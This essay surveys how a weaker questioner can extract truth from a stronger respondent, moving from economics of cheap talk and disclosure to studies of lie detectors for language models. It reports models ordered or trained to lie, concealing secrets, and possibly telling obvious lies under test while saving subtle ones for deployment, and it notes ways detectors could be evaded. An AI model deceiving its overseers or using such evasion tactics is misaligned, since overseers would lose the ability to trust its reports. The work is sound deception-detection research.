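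The manager can't get the specialist to give an honest exact figure here. If the manager believed the figure, a specialist who needed 50 days would ask for 60. If the manager subtracted 10 days to allow for this, the specialist would ask for 70, and would offset any larger deduction in the same way.

A vaguer answer can be honest. Suppose the specialist says only whether the repair will take more or less than 30 days. The manager then pays for the middle of the range, which is 15 days for the shorter range and 65 for the longer. A specialist who needs exactly 30 days wants 40, and has no preference because 40 is halfway between 15 and 65. A specialist who needs less time prefers 15 days and one who needs more prefers 65, so neither has a reason to lie.

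If the specialist's bias is b and the dividing line is c, the manager's two responses are c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A specialist at the dividing line wants c + b, which must lie halfway between those two responses. This gives c = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. At a bias of 0.25 the dividing line reaches 0, so the lower range disappears and the specialist's talk conveys nothing. Three ranges are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a specialist with a bias of 0.1 can convey at most two messages.

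| Specialist's bias | Most ranges that talk can convey | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 6 days |
| 5 days | 3 | 13 days |
| 10 days | 2 | 18 days |
| 25 days or more | 1 | 29 days |

The typical error in the table is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

In this model, the manager already knows the specialist's exact bias and draws the best possible conclusion from every message, so more intelligence wouldn't help. The specialist's incentives limit what the manager can learn. If a message reliably got the specialist a few more days, specialists with slightly shorter repairs would send it too, and it would no longer reliably indicate a longer repair. To learn more, the manager has to check something, change what the specialist wants, or commit in advance to a rule for responding.

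Wolitzky notes that a listener who commits to a rule can achieve more than one who doesn't. For example, the manager could promise to pay for as many days as the specialist asks for, up to 90. With a bias of 10 days, this would cut the typical error from 18 days to about 9. The manager would knowingly pay for too many days in most cases, but the specialist would no longer have any reason to be vague.

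This works because the specialist's wishes depend partly on the truth. A specialist who wants the ordering system switched on whether or not it works is harder to learn from, and Wolitzky notes that cheap talk then conveys nothing. A prover in an interactive proof also wants the verifier to accept the claim whether or not it is true, but the verifier can test the prover's answers, so they aren't cheap talk.

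An interrogator without such a test can sometimes ask for a comparison. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and doesn't care which one the buyer chooses. The seller can then say honestly which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But Wolitzky doubts the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one product would probably decide what the seller says.

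### When silence counts against the respondent

An interrogator can learn more from a respondent who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose the specialist has tested the system and has a printout of its score, from 0 to 100, that the manager can verify. If the manager assumed that a missing printout meant an average score of 50, every specialist with a higher score would show it. Only scores below 50 would stay hidden, and these average 25, so specialists with scores above 25 would show theirs too. Repeating this reasoning leads the manager to treat silence as a score of zero.

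Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general result of this kind for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" towards anything the salesman leaves out, and the salesman then does best to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer has to understand the salesman's motives and know when he is hiding something, but doesn't need to match his expertise.

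That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose all scores are equally likely, but there is one chance in ten that the specialist never ran the test, and the manager can't tell. Specialists with scores below about 24 can then stay silent and pass for specialists who never ran it. An AI system can do the same when the interrogator can't tell whether it knows the answer.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This inference is correct but may be of little use. If a system fails 950 of 1,000 tests, the specialist can show five of the 50 passes to a manager who has time to read only five results.

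### Rival informants

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informants isn't generally enough to protect a listener who is poorly informed or too unsophisticated to think of asking what is missing. But if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication.

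Suppose two specialists have the same test logs. One gains if the system goes live and the other gains if it doesn't. Any log entry that could change the decision helps one of them, so between them they show the manager everything relevant. The manager can rely on the entries shown without considering why a specialist might have left others out. Researchers who study debate hope for something similar, but the economic result requires evidence that the manager can verify and an opponent who has that evidence.

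*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the condition more generally. The whole truth comes out if the evidence is verifiable and, whatever the truth is, some informant wants it known. The paper also gives an example in which competition reduces the information people get. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish a test that shows each patient whether its drug will work well for them.

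| | Company B publishes nothing | Company B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A publishes nothing | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A publishes | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each company does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies coordinated, both would publish. But if each could also publish a test of its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, meaning neither company would gain by changing its choice while the other's stayed the same. An opponent in a debate is therefore much more useful if it can inspect the other side's evidence as well as present its own.

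Questioning rival informants may help even when the listener can't verify anything. Wolitzky describes a listener who questions two informants and, if they disagree, does something that both dislike. Neither informant then gains by lying while the other tells the truth. Both may still gain by telling the same lie, so the arrangement depends on how well collusion is prevented.

### Questions that catch only limited liars

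With no evidence and no rival, the interrogator has only questions. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) shows that questions can be enough if the liar's reasoning is limited. In its example, someone wants to accept scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history.

Three direct questions have eight possible sets of answers, of which four are acceptable. A liar who notices no pattern in the acceptable answers guesses right half the time. A slightly better liar notices that anyone who says no to one field must say yes to the other two, and always succeeds.

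The interrogator can instead ask whether the scholar knows each of three books. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that each book is familiar only to people interested in a particular pair of fields, such as law and economics. An acceptable scholar then knows either all three books or exactly one. One answer no longer determines any other, so the liar has to notice how two answers together determine the third. The interrogator can also add four questions that each get a yes from only one type of acceptable scholar.

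| Liar's ability | Three direct questions | Three books | Seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices only answers that never vary | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Notices when one answer settles another | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Notices when two answers settle another | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows how often each liar succeeds. When there are many types of acceptable person, the interrogator can do far better against limited liars. With 100 types and 100 suitable questions, a liar who notices only when a single answer settles another would succeed less than once in 10²⁸ attempts. But a liar who can work out how up to 99 answers together settle another will always succeed, on any questionnaire.

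The model excludes easier ways for the liar to win by assuming that the liar can't copy an accepted form or infer from the questions what kind of person the interrogator wants. A liar who could infer this would answer as that person would, much as the human simulator gives the answer that people expect. Glazer and Rubinstein write that the interrogator "would be helpless" against a liar who knew all the acceptable answers. The completed questionnaire would contain no sign of the deception.

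### Five disagreements

The four camps predict different outcomes when a weaker party questions a stronger one. Researchers can test at least five of these differences, often with language models of different strengths.

1. Do language models answer questions differently when they are lying? Research on police interviews suggests that they might, while sceptics expect any such signs to disappear as models become more capable.
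2. Are answers that agree with one another more likely to be true? Proof theorists have shown that agreement can be strong evidence if the questions have the right structure and the respondents can't communicate. Sceptics reply that a good enough simulation of human beliefs would be consistent too.
3. Does a weaker judge reach the truth more often after hearing two opposed experts than after hearing one? Researchers on debate expect so, but an obfuscated argument could defeat an honest expert.
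4. How quickly does reliability fall as the gap in ability grows? A sound proof should keep working at any gap, whereas the sceptical argument suggests that methods based on human judgment may fail suddenly.
5. If training rewards a respondent for convincing the judge, does it become more truthful or only more persuasive? Debate depends on the first outcome, and sceptics expect the second.

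## Do language models give themselves away under questioning?

This is the easiest of the five disagreements to study by experiment. Researchers can order a language model to lie thousands of times, and they can return the conversation to the same point before each new question, which is impossible with a human suspect. Lying often leaves traces in a model's answers or its internal activity. But the traces differ between kinds of lies, so a detector trained on one kind often misses others.

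### Forty-eight unrelated questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presented an early lie detector for language models. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. After each answer, the researchers asked the model the same 48 yes/no questions. Some were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Others were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest had no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. A simple statistical formula turned the 48 answers into a probability that the model had just lied.

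Such detectors are usually measured by their AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The formula's training examples of lying all came from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to lie. On topics that were not in its training data, the formula's AUC was above 0.99. It also worked on most of the other models the researchers tried, but it did no better than guessing on one small model trained to lie.

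Lies were harder to detect when nobody had told the model to lie. In one scenario, GPT-3.5 played a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet, and a customer asked about the health of a dog breed that often falls ill. The AUC in scenarios like this was 0.76. The factual questions on their own were almost useless (AUC 0.53), since a model that lies to sell a dog has no reason to lie about unrelated facts. Asking "Did you just lie?" didn't work, because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

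The detector seems to respond more to whether the model will keep lying than to the lie it has just told. Its verdicts closely tracked how often the model lied in its next answers, and it could miss a lie if the model was then told to be truthful. This should be a serious weakness against a respondent that lies only once, about the thing that matters. But the detector still reached 0.98 with models told to lie about a single topic.

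Pacchiardi and colleagues expected better liars to give less suspicious answers to the questions about lying. They were more hopeful about the questions with no right answer, because a liar can't easily work out how an honest model would answer them. They didn't know why those questions worked.

### Newer and larger models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried the unrelated questions on 31 newer models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest, and compared this method with three other detectors. Two are probes, small classifiers that look for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes as it works. One probe reads these numbers while the model gives its answer, and the other reads them while the model replies to "Did you lie?" The third detector is a separate language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning and answer.

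The researchers first ordered the models to lie about trivia, using 64 different instructions that ranged from direct commands to role play. All four detectors did better on more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71), although a sceptic would expect them to do worse. But nobody had asked these models to evade a detector, and a more capable model may be more consistent in following an order to lie, which would make its lies easier to recognise.

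The second experiment used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One treats every user as a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it chooses the feminine form of the verb and writes in its reasoning that the user is female. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers that it has no information. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

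| Detector | Ordered lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Probe at "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

The judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82% on the trained-in lies. This figure is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning.

Part of the drop in the table comes from the threshold above which each detector flags a response as suspicious. Cooney and colleagues set it so that a detector would flag only 1% of ordinary conversations. On the trained-in lies, the first probe still had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it scored a lie above an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Correcting it requires labelled examples from the same liar, which an interrogator meeting a new liar doesn't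 have.

To test whether the training had caused the poor results, the researchers gave the gender secret as a plain instruction to models that hadn't had that training. The unrelated questions and the first probe still did little better than chance, so they probably failed because of the type of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 85% with the instruction, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it relies on. All 13 trained liars came from two models of the same size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models would hide their secrets better.

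Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that both the unrelated questions and a probe performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

### A small judge that already knows the answer

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to catch lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The teams could use a judge model with only 9 billion. The unrelated questions achieved 51% balanced accuracy on the contest's validation data. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached an AUC of 0.93 without looking inside the suspect models, and a rival reached about 0.95 on the last day.

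EleutherAI's judge first answers the question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, removing the hedging and personality. Finally, it decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It makes this decision twice, with the two options swapped the second time, to cancel any preference for the option listed first.

The judge was much smaller than the suspects, which suggests that a weak interrogator can catch a smarter liar. But EleutherAI suspects that most of the lies contradicted common knowledge. In the practice data, for example, one model claimed that Fiji was a brand of bottled water. A judge can catch that lie because it knows what Fiji is.

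EleutherAI tested how much this matters with 120 trivia questions. Gemma, one of the suspect models, always answered half of them correctly and the other half incorrectly. The researchers paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Three judge models still told the two groups apart, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with an AUC of 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so a judge's ability to answer a question helps predict whether another model can answer it.

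The method therefore depends on the knowledge gap being small. If the specialist in the database example says the logs show no errors, the manager can't use general knowledge to check the claim. EleutherAI makes a similar point about its work with AI agents, where a report may mislead because of how the agent weighed the evidence and contain no single claim that a weaker judge could look up.

### People who questioned two models

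In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival tried to catch a lying model. Each player read a short case file, for instance about an offensive email sent from the festival's account, and could then ask two copies of GPT-4.1 up to four questions each. One copy had instructions to tell the truth and the other had permission to lie. Each copy tried to persuade the player to shut down the other.

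In 415 completed games, players picked the liar 235 times, or 56.6%. That is slightly better than guessing and close to the 54% that people average when they judge other people. Asking more questions didn't help, since players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused an agent directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), though the difference could be due to chance.

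The two agents did answer differently:

| | Honest agent | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75 | 71 |
| Answers that contain a hedge | 17% | 30% |
| Questions asked back, per ten answers | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Candussio and colleagues built a formula from these three features and the use of trailing dots. It compared the two agents in each game and picked the liar 75.6% of the time. Simply choosing the agent that wrote less was right in 60.8% of games.

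So the interrogators were part of the problem. The useful evidence on the screen was in how the agents spoke, and most players made little use of it. They mainly looked for contradictions in what the agents said. In nearly two-thirds of games, players asked both agents similar questions, and many players asked about details of the case. These tactics are sensible for a detective who can compare the answers with a witness's account or fingerprints, but the players had nothing of the kind.

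The comparison still puts the players at a disadvantage, because the researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of games in which they had labeled the liar, while the players had no training. The police trainees who did so well with withheld evidence had also learned what to look for. The formula's advantage may not last, because a liar that knew about it could write slightly longer answers and stop asking questions back without changing its story.

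### Getting hold of what a model withholds

An interrogator may care more about learning the fact a liar is hiding than about catching the liar. The censored Chinese models offer a realistic test because nobody built them for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on censored subjects and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

In the interrogation condition, the model answered each question ten times and the answers were pooled. A fact counted as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. There were no follow-up questions, so this measures the interrogator's persistence more than its skill. The smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts, and 73% after additional training on general examples of honesty. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have been in the model already.

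No method got rid of all the false answers. The questions also made the interrogator's job somewhat easier, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused to answer. A model that never let the truth slip would be harder to interrogate.

The censored models were good at judging their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed the larger model one of its answers as if another model had written it, it detected false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking it directly whether its last answer was accurate also worked, but produced more false alarms. The smaller model, when asked directly, reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The models' developers apparently trained them to give false answers, but not to defend those answers when they seemed to come from someone else.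 A developer could presumably add that training.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a particular word, an instruction in code, and the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. When asked for it directly, the trained models usually refused, which gave the auditor no information about the secret.

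The most successful methods changed the form of the conversation so that the model's training in secrecy no longer applied. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender, but much less often on the secret word. The methods don't require access to the model's internals, but they do require more control over the conversation than an ordinary user may have, and a detective has no equivalent. Cywiński and colleagues add that a person might have uncovered these secrets by asking ordinary questions over several turns, which they didn't test. They had also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and a blind guess at the user's gender is right half the time.

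### How much does looking inside help?

Reading a model's internal calculations has so far given interrogators an uneven advantage. The advantage ought to be large, since a model must represent a secret somewhere in those calculations to act on it. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, reading them improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, but less than the best methods that used only the conversation. They suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves nothing in the calculations to read.

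In an earlier version of their study, internal methods looked much better at finding the secret word. The training data had contained little besides the secret, so the secret affected everything the model computed. When the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations, most of that advantage disappeared. Internal methods might work even less well on a model that picked up a secret during ordinary training.

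The contest produced similar results. Adding signals from inside the suspect models raised EleutherAI's AUC only from 0.93 to 0.95. EleutherAI also tested five simple probes on a wide range of lies, and each probe, on at least one set, rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access to a model's internal layers affects lie detection. They trained detectors on lies from Liars' Bench that models were instructed to tell. With 3,000 labelled examples and no internal layers, the AUC was 0.90. With one layer, it was 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added very little. One layer of internal data may therefore help an outside auditor more than a much larger collection of transcripts.

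All of those figures are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. With full access and all the data, the AUC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. Two of the detectors did slightly worse than guessing on one of the other kinds, in which the model deliberately chose a wrong answer for a user with harmful intentions. More training examples often worsened results on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues think the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which these other lies lack.

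This is a serious limitation for an interrogator. Internal access is most useful when the interrogator already has many labelled examples of the lie in question, and a respondent that lies for its own reasons will not supply them.

### Testing for recognition

An older technique, the concealed information test, doesn't depend on spotting lies. The psychologist David Lykken developed it for criminal suspects in the 1950s. Suppose someone stole money from a briefcase and the police have kept that detail secret. The examiner asks whether the money was in a drawer, a coat, a briefcase, a safe or a flowerpot, and measures how much the suspect sweats at each option. The suspect may deny all five, but the examiner checks only whether the briefcase produces the strongest reaction.

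Innocent suspects may be terrified, but they have no reason to react more strongly to a briefcase than to a flowerpot. If the five options are equally plausible, the true one will produce their strongest reaction only one time in five. Over six such questions, the probability that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the true detail at least four times is about 1.7%. The examiner can calculate this without knowing anything about how nervous suspects behave. Asking "Did you steal the money?" doesn't protect innocent people in this way, because they can find that question more upsetting than any other.

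The calculation limits only false accusations. A guilty suspect may still pass the test by not having noticed the detail, or by managing to react to the decoys as well. The test is also useless once newspapers have published the details, because innocent people will recognise them too.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted the idea to test whether a model that gets a question wrong doesn't know the answer or is hiding it, which the wrong answer alone can't show. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The test doesn't depend on any statement being true or false, since the tester only wants to know which option the model recognises.

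The test starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. It records the model's internal activity at the end of each option, then calculates the average difference between the activity at the right option and the activity at the wrong ones. That difference defines a direction. On a new question, the test treats the option whose activity lies furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises as correct.

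The test can distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that doesn't know it. When eight models were told to give wrong answers to questions they could answer, the test still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. It reached 90% or more on two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities. When Dingeto used training to remove one model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, the figure fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

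The police must know the true detail, but Dingeto's tester needs only a list of candidate answers that includes it, which is a big advantage for a weaker interrogator. However, the test works only on questions with such a list, and flagging concealment also requires a copy of the model from before it learned to hide anything. The test's direction also comes from exam questions whose answers people already know. On such questions, the direct translator and the human simulator from Christiano and colleagues' diamond vault would usually agree, so the results don't show which of the two the test resembles.

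The test can also fail against a determined liar. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, and the test's result fell to the level for questions whose answers the model didn't know, even though the model kept its knowledge.

### How does anyone know that the model is lying?

Nearly all the lies in these experiments came from an order or from special training. The salesperson scenarios and the censored models produce lies closer to those a model might tell in real use, but researchers have far fewer of these cases. A detector that works by recognising when a model is following an order to deceive may miss lies told without one.

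It is also doubtful that models trained to lie are really lying. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of trained models from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. A model that learns to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned only to repeat the denial, without having any belief about the user's gender. When Cooney and colleagues tested one earlier model that was supposed to believe its users were women, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in situations unlike its training. A detector that finds no sign of lying in such a model may be right.

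Their own models did better on this check, though not perfectly. The two pairs trained to assume a gender did so in 60% and 78% of new situations where gender was relevant. Some of the lies in such tests may therefore be mislabeled.

Another problem is that Liars' Bench counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not the model wants to mislead. EleutherAI found an example in which the model first said that Ankara was in Turkey, then announced that it would give a deceptive answer and said that Ankara was in Luxembourg. This meets the definition but would mislead nobody. A detector gets credit for catching it, but that doesn't show how well the detector would do with a respondent that wanted the listener to believe the lie.

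Better checks on what a model believes would remove some of these errors, but they also create a bias. To label an answer a lie, researchers must first show that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Every test set therefore leaves out the lies that nobody knows how to detect, which are the ones the sceptics worry about most. Late-2026 models also often suspect that someone is testing them, and Cooney and colleagues warn that such a model could tell obvious lies during a test and save its subtler ones for real use.

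## Do consistent answers show that the respondent is truthful?

The festival players who questioned two language models mainly looked for contradictions. This is a natural method for a weaker interrogator because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a specialist says on Friday that the tests took two hours and on Monday that they took three, even a manager who knows nothing about databases can tell that at least one answer is false.

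### Why a contradiction proves more than agreement

True statements never contradict each other. A set of answers that contains a contradiction must therefore include a false one, however clever the respondent is. But false statements can fit together too. Suppose the specialist never ran any tests:

| The manager asks | The specialist answers |
|---|---|
| How many tests did you run? | 120 |
| How many were in each batch? | 50, 40 and 30 |
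| When did each batch start and end? | 1:00 to 1:50, 2:00 to 2:40, 3:00 to 3:30 |
| How long did the testing take, without breaks? | Two hours |
| How long did a test take on average? | One minute |

The batches add up to 120 tests and the times add up to two hours, yet every answer is false. The specialist only has to imagine one afternoon of testing and describe it. An honest specialist who misremembers the second batch as 45 tests would fail this consistency check.

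Consistent answers are still evidence of honesty if liars give them less often than honest people do. Suppose the specialist has a 50% chance of lying, and that honest specialists pass a consistency check 90% of the time and liars 30%. A pass then raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 75%. If liars also pass 90% of the time, it stays at 50%. The value of the check therefore depends on how hard it is for this particular liar to stay consistent.

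### Liars who repeat themselves

The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall interviewed liars and truthful people several times over about eleven days. The liars were at least as consistent, although many people expect liars to contradict themselves. In their explanation, liars try to repeat what they said last time, while truthful people try to remember what happened, and their memories change a little.

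Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, argue that those experiments made it easy for liars to repeat their answers. The participants knew that more interviews were coming, and a liar could foresee the questions because they were about central events. Masip's team designed an interview to make repeating answers harder.

Half of the 48 criminology students in the study stole a wallet from a seminar room. The other half spent time in an office, where they played Tetris, did some arithmetic, looked up dinosaurs on Wikipedia and watched part of a documentary. Every student then had to convince an interviewer that they had been in the office. Before the interview, the thieves could ask the experimenter anything about what went on there, but only 5 of their 215 questions were about incidental details.

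The interviewer asked 16 short questions, half about the tasks and half about details such as the number of chairs, and warned that slow answers would look suspicious. A week later, without notice, a different interviewer asked the students the same questions.

Innocent students gave the same answer both times to 89% of the questions, and thieves to 71%. A statistical rule based on this difference classified 69% of the students correctly. Using evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", classified 88% correctly, and a score that credited only answers that were both repeated and not evasive classified 94% correctly. Consistency alone was much less accurate than comparing the answers with what had really been in the office, which separated the two groups perfectly.

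Thieves repeated 76% of their answers about incidental details but only 67% of those about the tasks, so the incidental questions did not work as a consistency test as the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that people remember an answer they had to invent under pressure.

Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, then tested whether people could apply these rules. They gave transcripts of the interviews to 475 psychology students and 142 Spanish police officers. They told most groups to count certain kinds of answer and compare the total with a cutoff.

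| Instructions | Students' accuracy | Officers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count repeated answers | 65% | 60% |
| Count repeated answers about the tasks only | 74% | 72% |
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Count evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Count repeated answers that are not evasive | 88% | 93% |
| Compare with the correct answers | 99% | 99% |

Readers who counted only repeated answers did worse than readers given no instructions. They were particularly poor at recognising honest suspects, apparently because they noticed every small lapse about incidental details. The uninstructed readers also looked for consistency, but they considered doubt and vagueness too.

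The cutoffs came from the same 48 students' interviews, so the high figures show that people can follow the rules, but not that the rules would work on new suspects. Masip and colleagues think it is too early for police to use the method, partly because real suspects may expect a second interview. A language model that can reread its earlier answers can stay consistent even more easily than a suspect who has rehearsed.

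### Systems that nobody can mark

Consistency checks attracted AI researchers because people can't grade the work of a system that is better than they are at the task. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr started with chess in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. A beginner who couldn't evaluate the position can still notice when a chess program rates the original and rotated versions differently.

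Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at 0% after Black played it, so at least one of those estimates was badly wrong.

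Such failures became rarer as the program got stronger. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search aimed at large contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. An interrogator who finds none in a random sample may therefore have missed some that a targeted search would find.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. We can tell that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the correct bail decision.

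In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked the consistency of predictions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out no more than $1. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee this way.

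Forecasters that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, partly because better models are better at both. Across all ten types of check, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks, including the check that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. It breaks the rule for conditional probabilities. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, then the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster says 50%. The two checks based on that rule were among the best guides to accuracy, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92. Varied questions rule out more false stories than repetitive ones, but a forecaster that coherently described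 an imaginary world would still pass all ten checks.

### One model cross-examines another

An interrogator can also write questions to suit the claim. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model questions another about a claim it has made, follows up on the answers, and decides whether to accept the claim. One model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, but named Hymenaeus when the questioning model asked who the god of marriage was.

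Cohen and colleagues ran each examination three times and took the majority verdict. With ChatGPT in both roles, the majority verdict caught 76% to 84% of the false claims across four sets of factual questions, and at least 82% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

The examiner's failures are more informative for an interrogator who faces a liar. In a sample of 96 examinations, when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had also given wrong answers to supporting questions about 80% of the time. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned about the corners, the model answered that three edges meet at each one. The two answers were consistent because both are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

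*Cross-Examiner*, a 2025 method, automates a similar check. It works out which yes/no answers should follow from a model's explanation, then compares them with the answers the model actually gives. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* lists cross-examination and consistency checks among the ways to detect deception. But Cohen and colleagues were mostly testing for honest mistakes, and Fluri and colleagues only suggested that their checks might also expose lies.

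Cohen and colleagues did include claims that they had asked the models to make up. ChatGPT, acting as examiner, rejected between 87% and 99% of these. However, some were absurd, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. The instructions for the questioning also didn't tell the model to defend its false claim, which a liar with a reason to be believed would try to do.

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, provide more direct evidence from models instructed to lie consistently. After a model lied and then worked on an unrelated task, the researchers asked it about the same matter again. OpenAI's o1 lied again in 91% of its follow-up answers, and 75% of those lies were consistent with the original, so about 69% of its lies would have passed a consistency check. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 usually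 told the truth the second time, so at most about 5% of their lies would have passed.

Inconsistency was associated with deception in the last two models, but probably because they stopped following the instruction to lie. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that models failed when they couldn't reliably combine that instruction with what they had said earlier. If so, better reasoning should make liars more consistent. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones reason much better. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar limit for detectors that rely on the monitor's own knowledge. They catch a strategic deceiver only if it makes a mistake.

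### Mistakes that never vary

A model may repeat the same false answer every time even without any intention to deceive. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. Errors that varied between samples were much less common in larger models than in small ones, but errors that were the same every time were about as common or slightly more common. These consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

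A standard detector, which treats variation between samples as a sign of error, worked well on the errors that varied, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. On the constant errors its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which ranges from worse than guessing to slightly better.

Choosing a more consistent model may not help either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. A model might, for example, rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then fail to choose that option. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in medical knowledge. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds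 of a mistake.

The link is based on only ten models, and it became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their twelve tests. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. Some models may approve of whatever they have written, which would make them very consistent but very poor at checking their own work.

### Copies, rewinding and repetition

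An interrogator who controls the software can question separate copies of a model, ask one question thousands of times, and rewind a conversation to erase the last answer. A detective can question two suspects separately but can't make either forget the last interview. After a rewind, a lying model can't repeat a story from memory unless the system keeps notes somewhere else.

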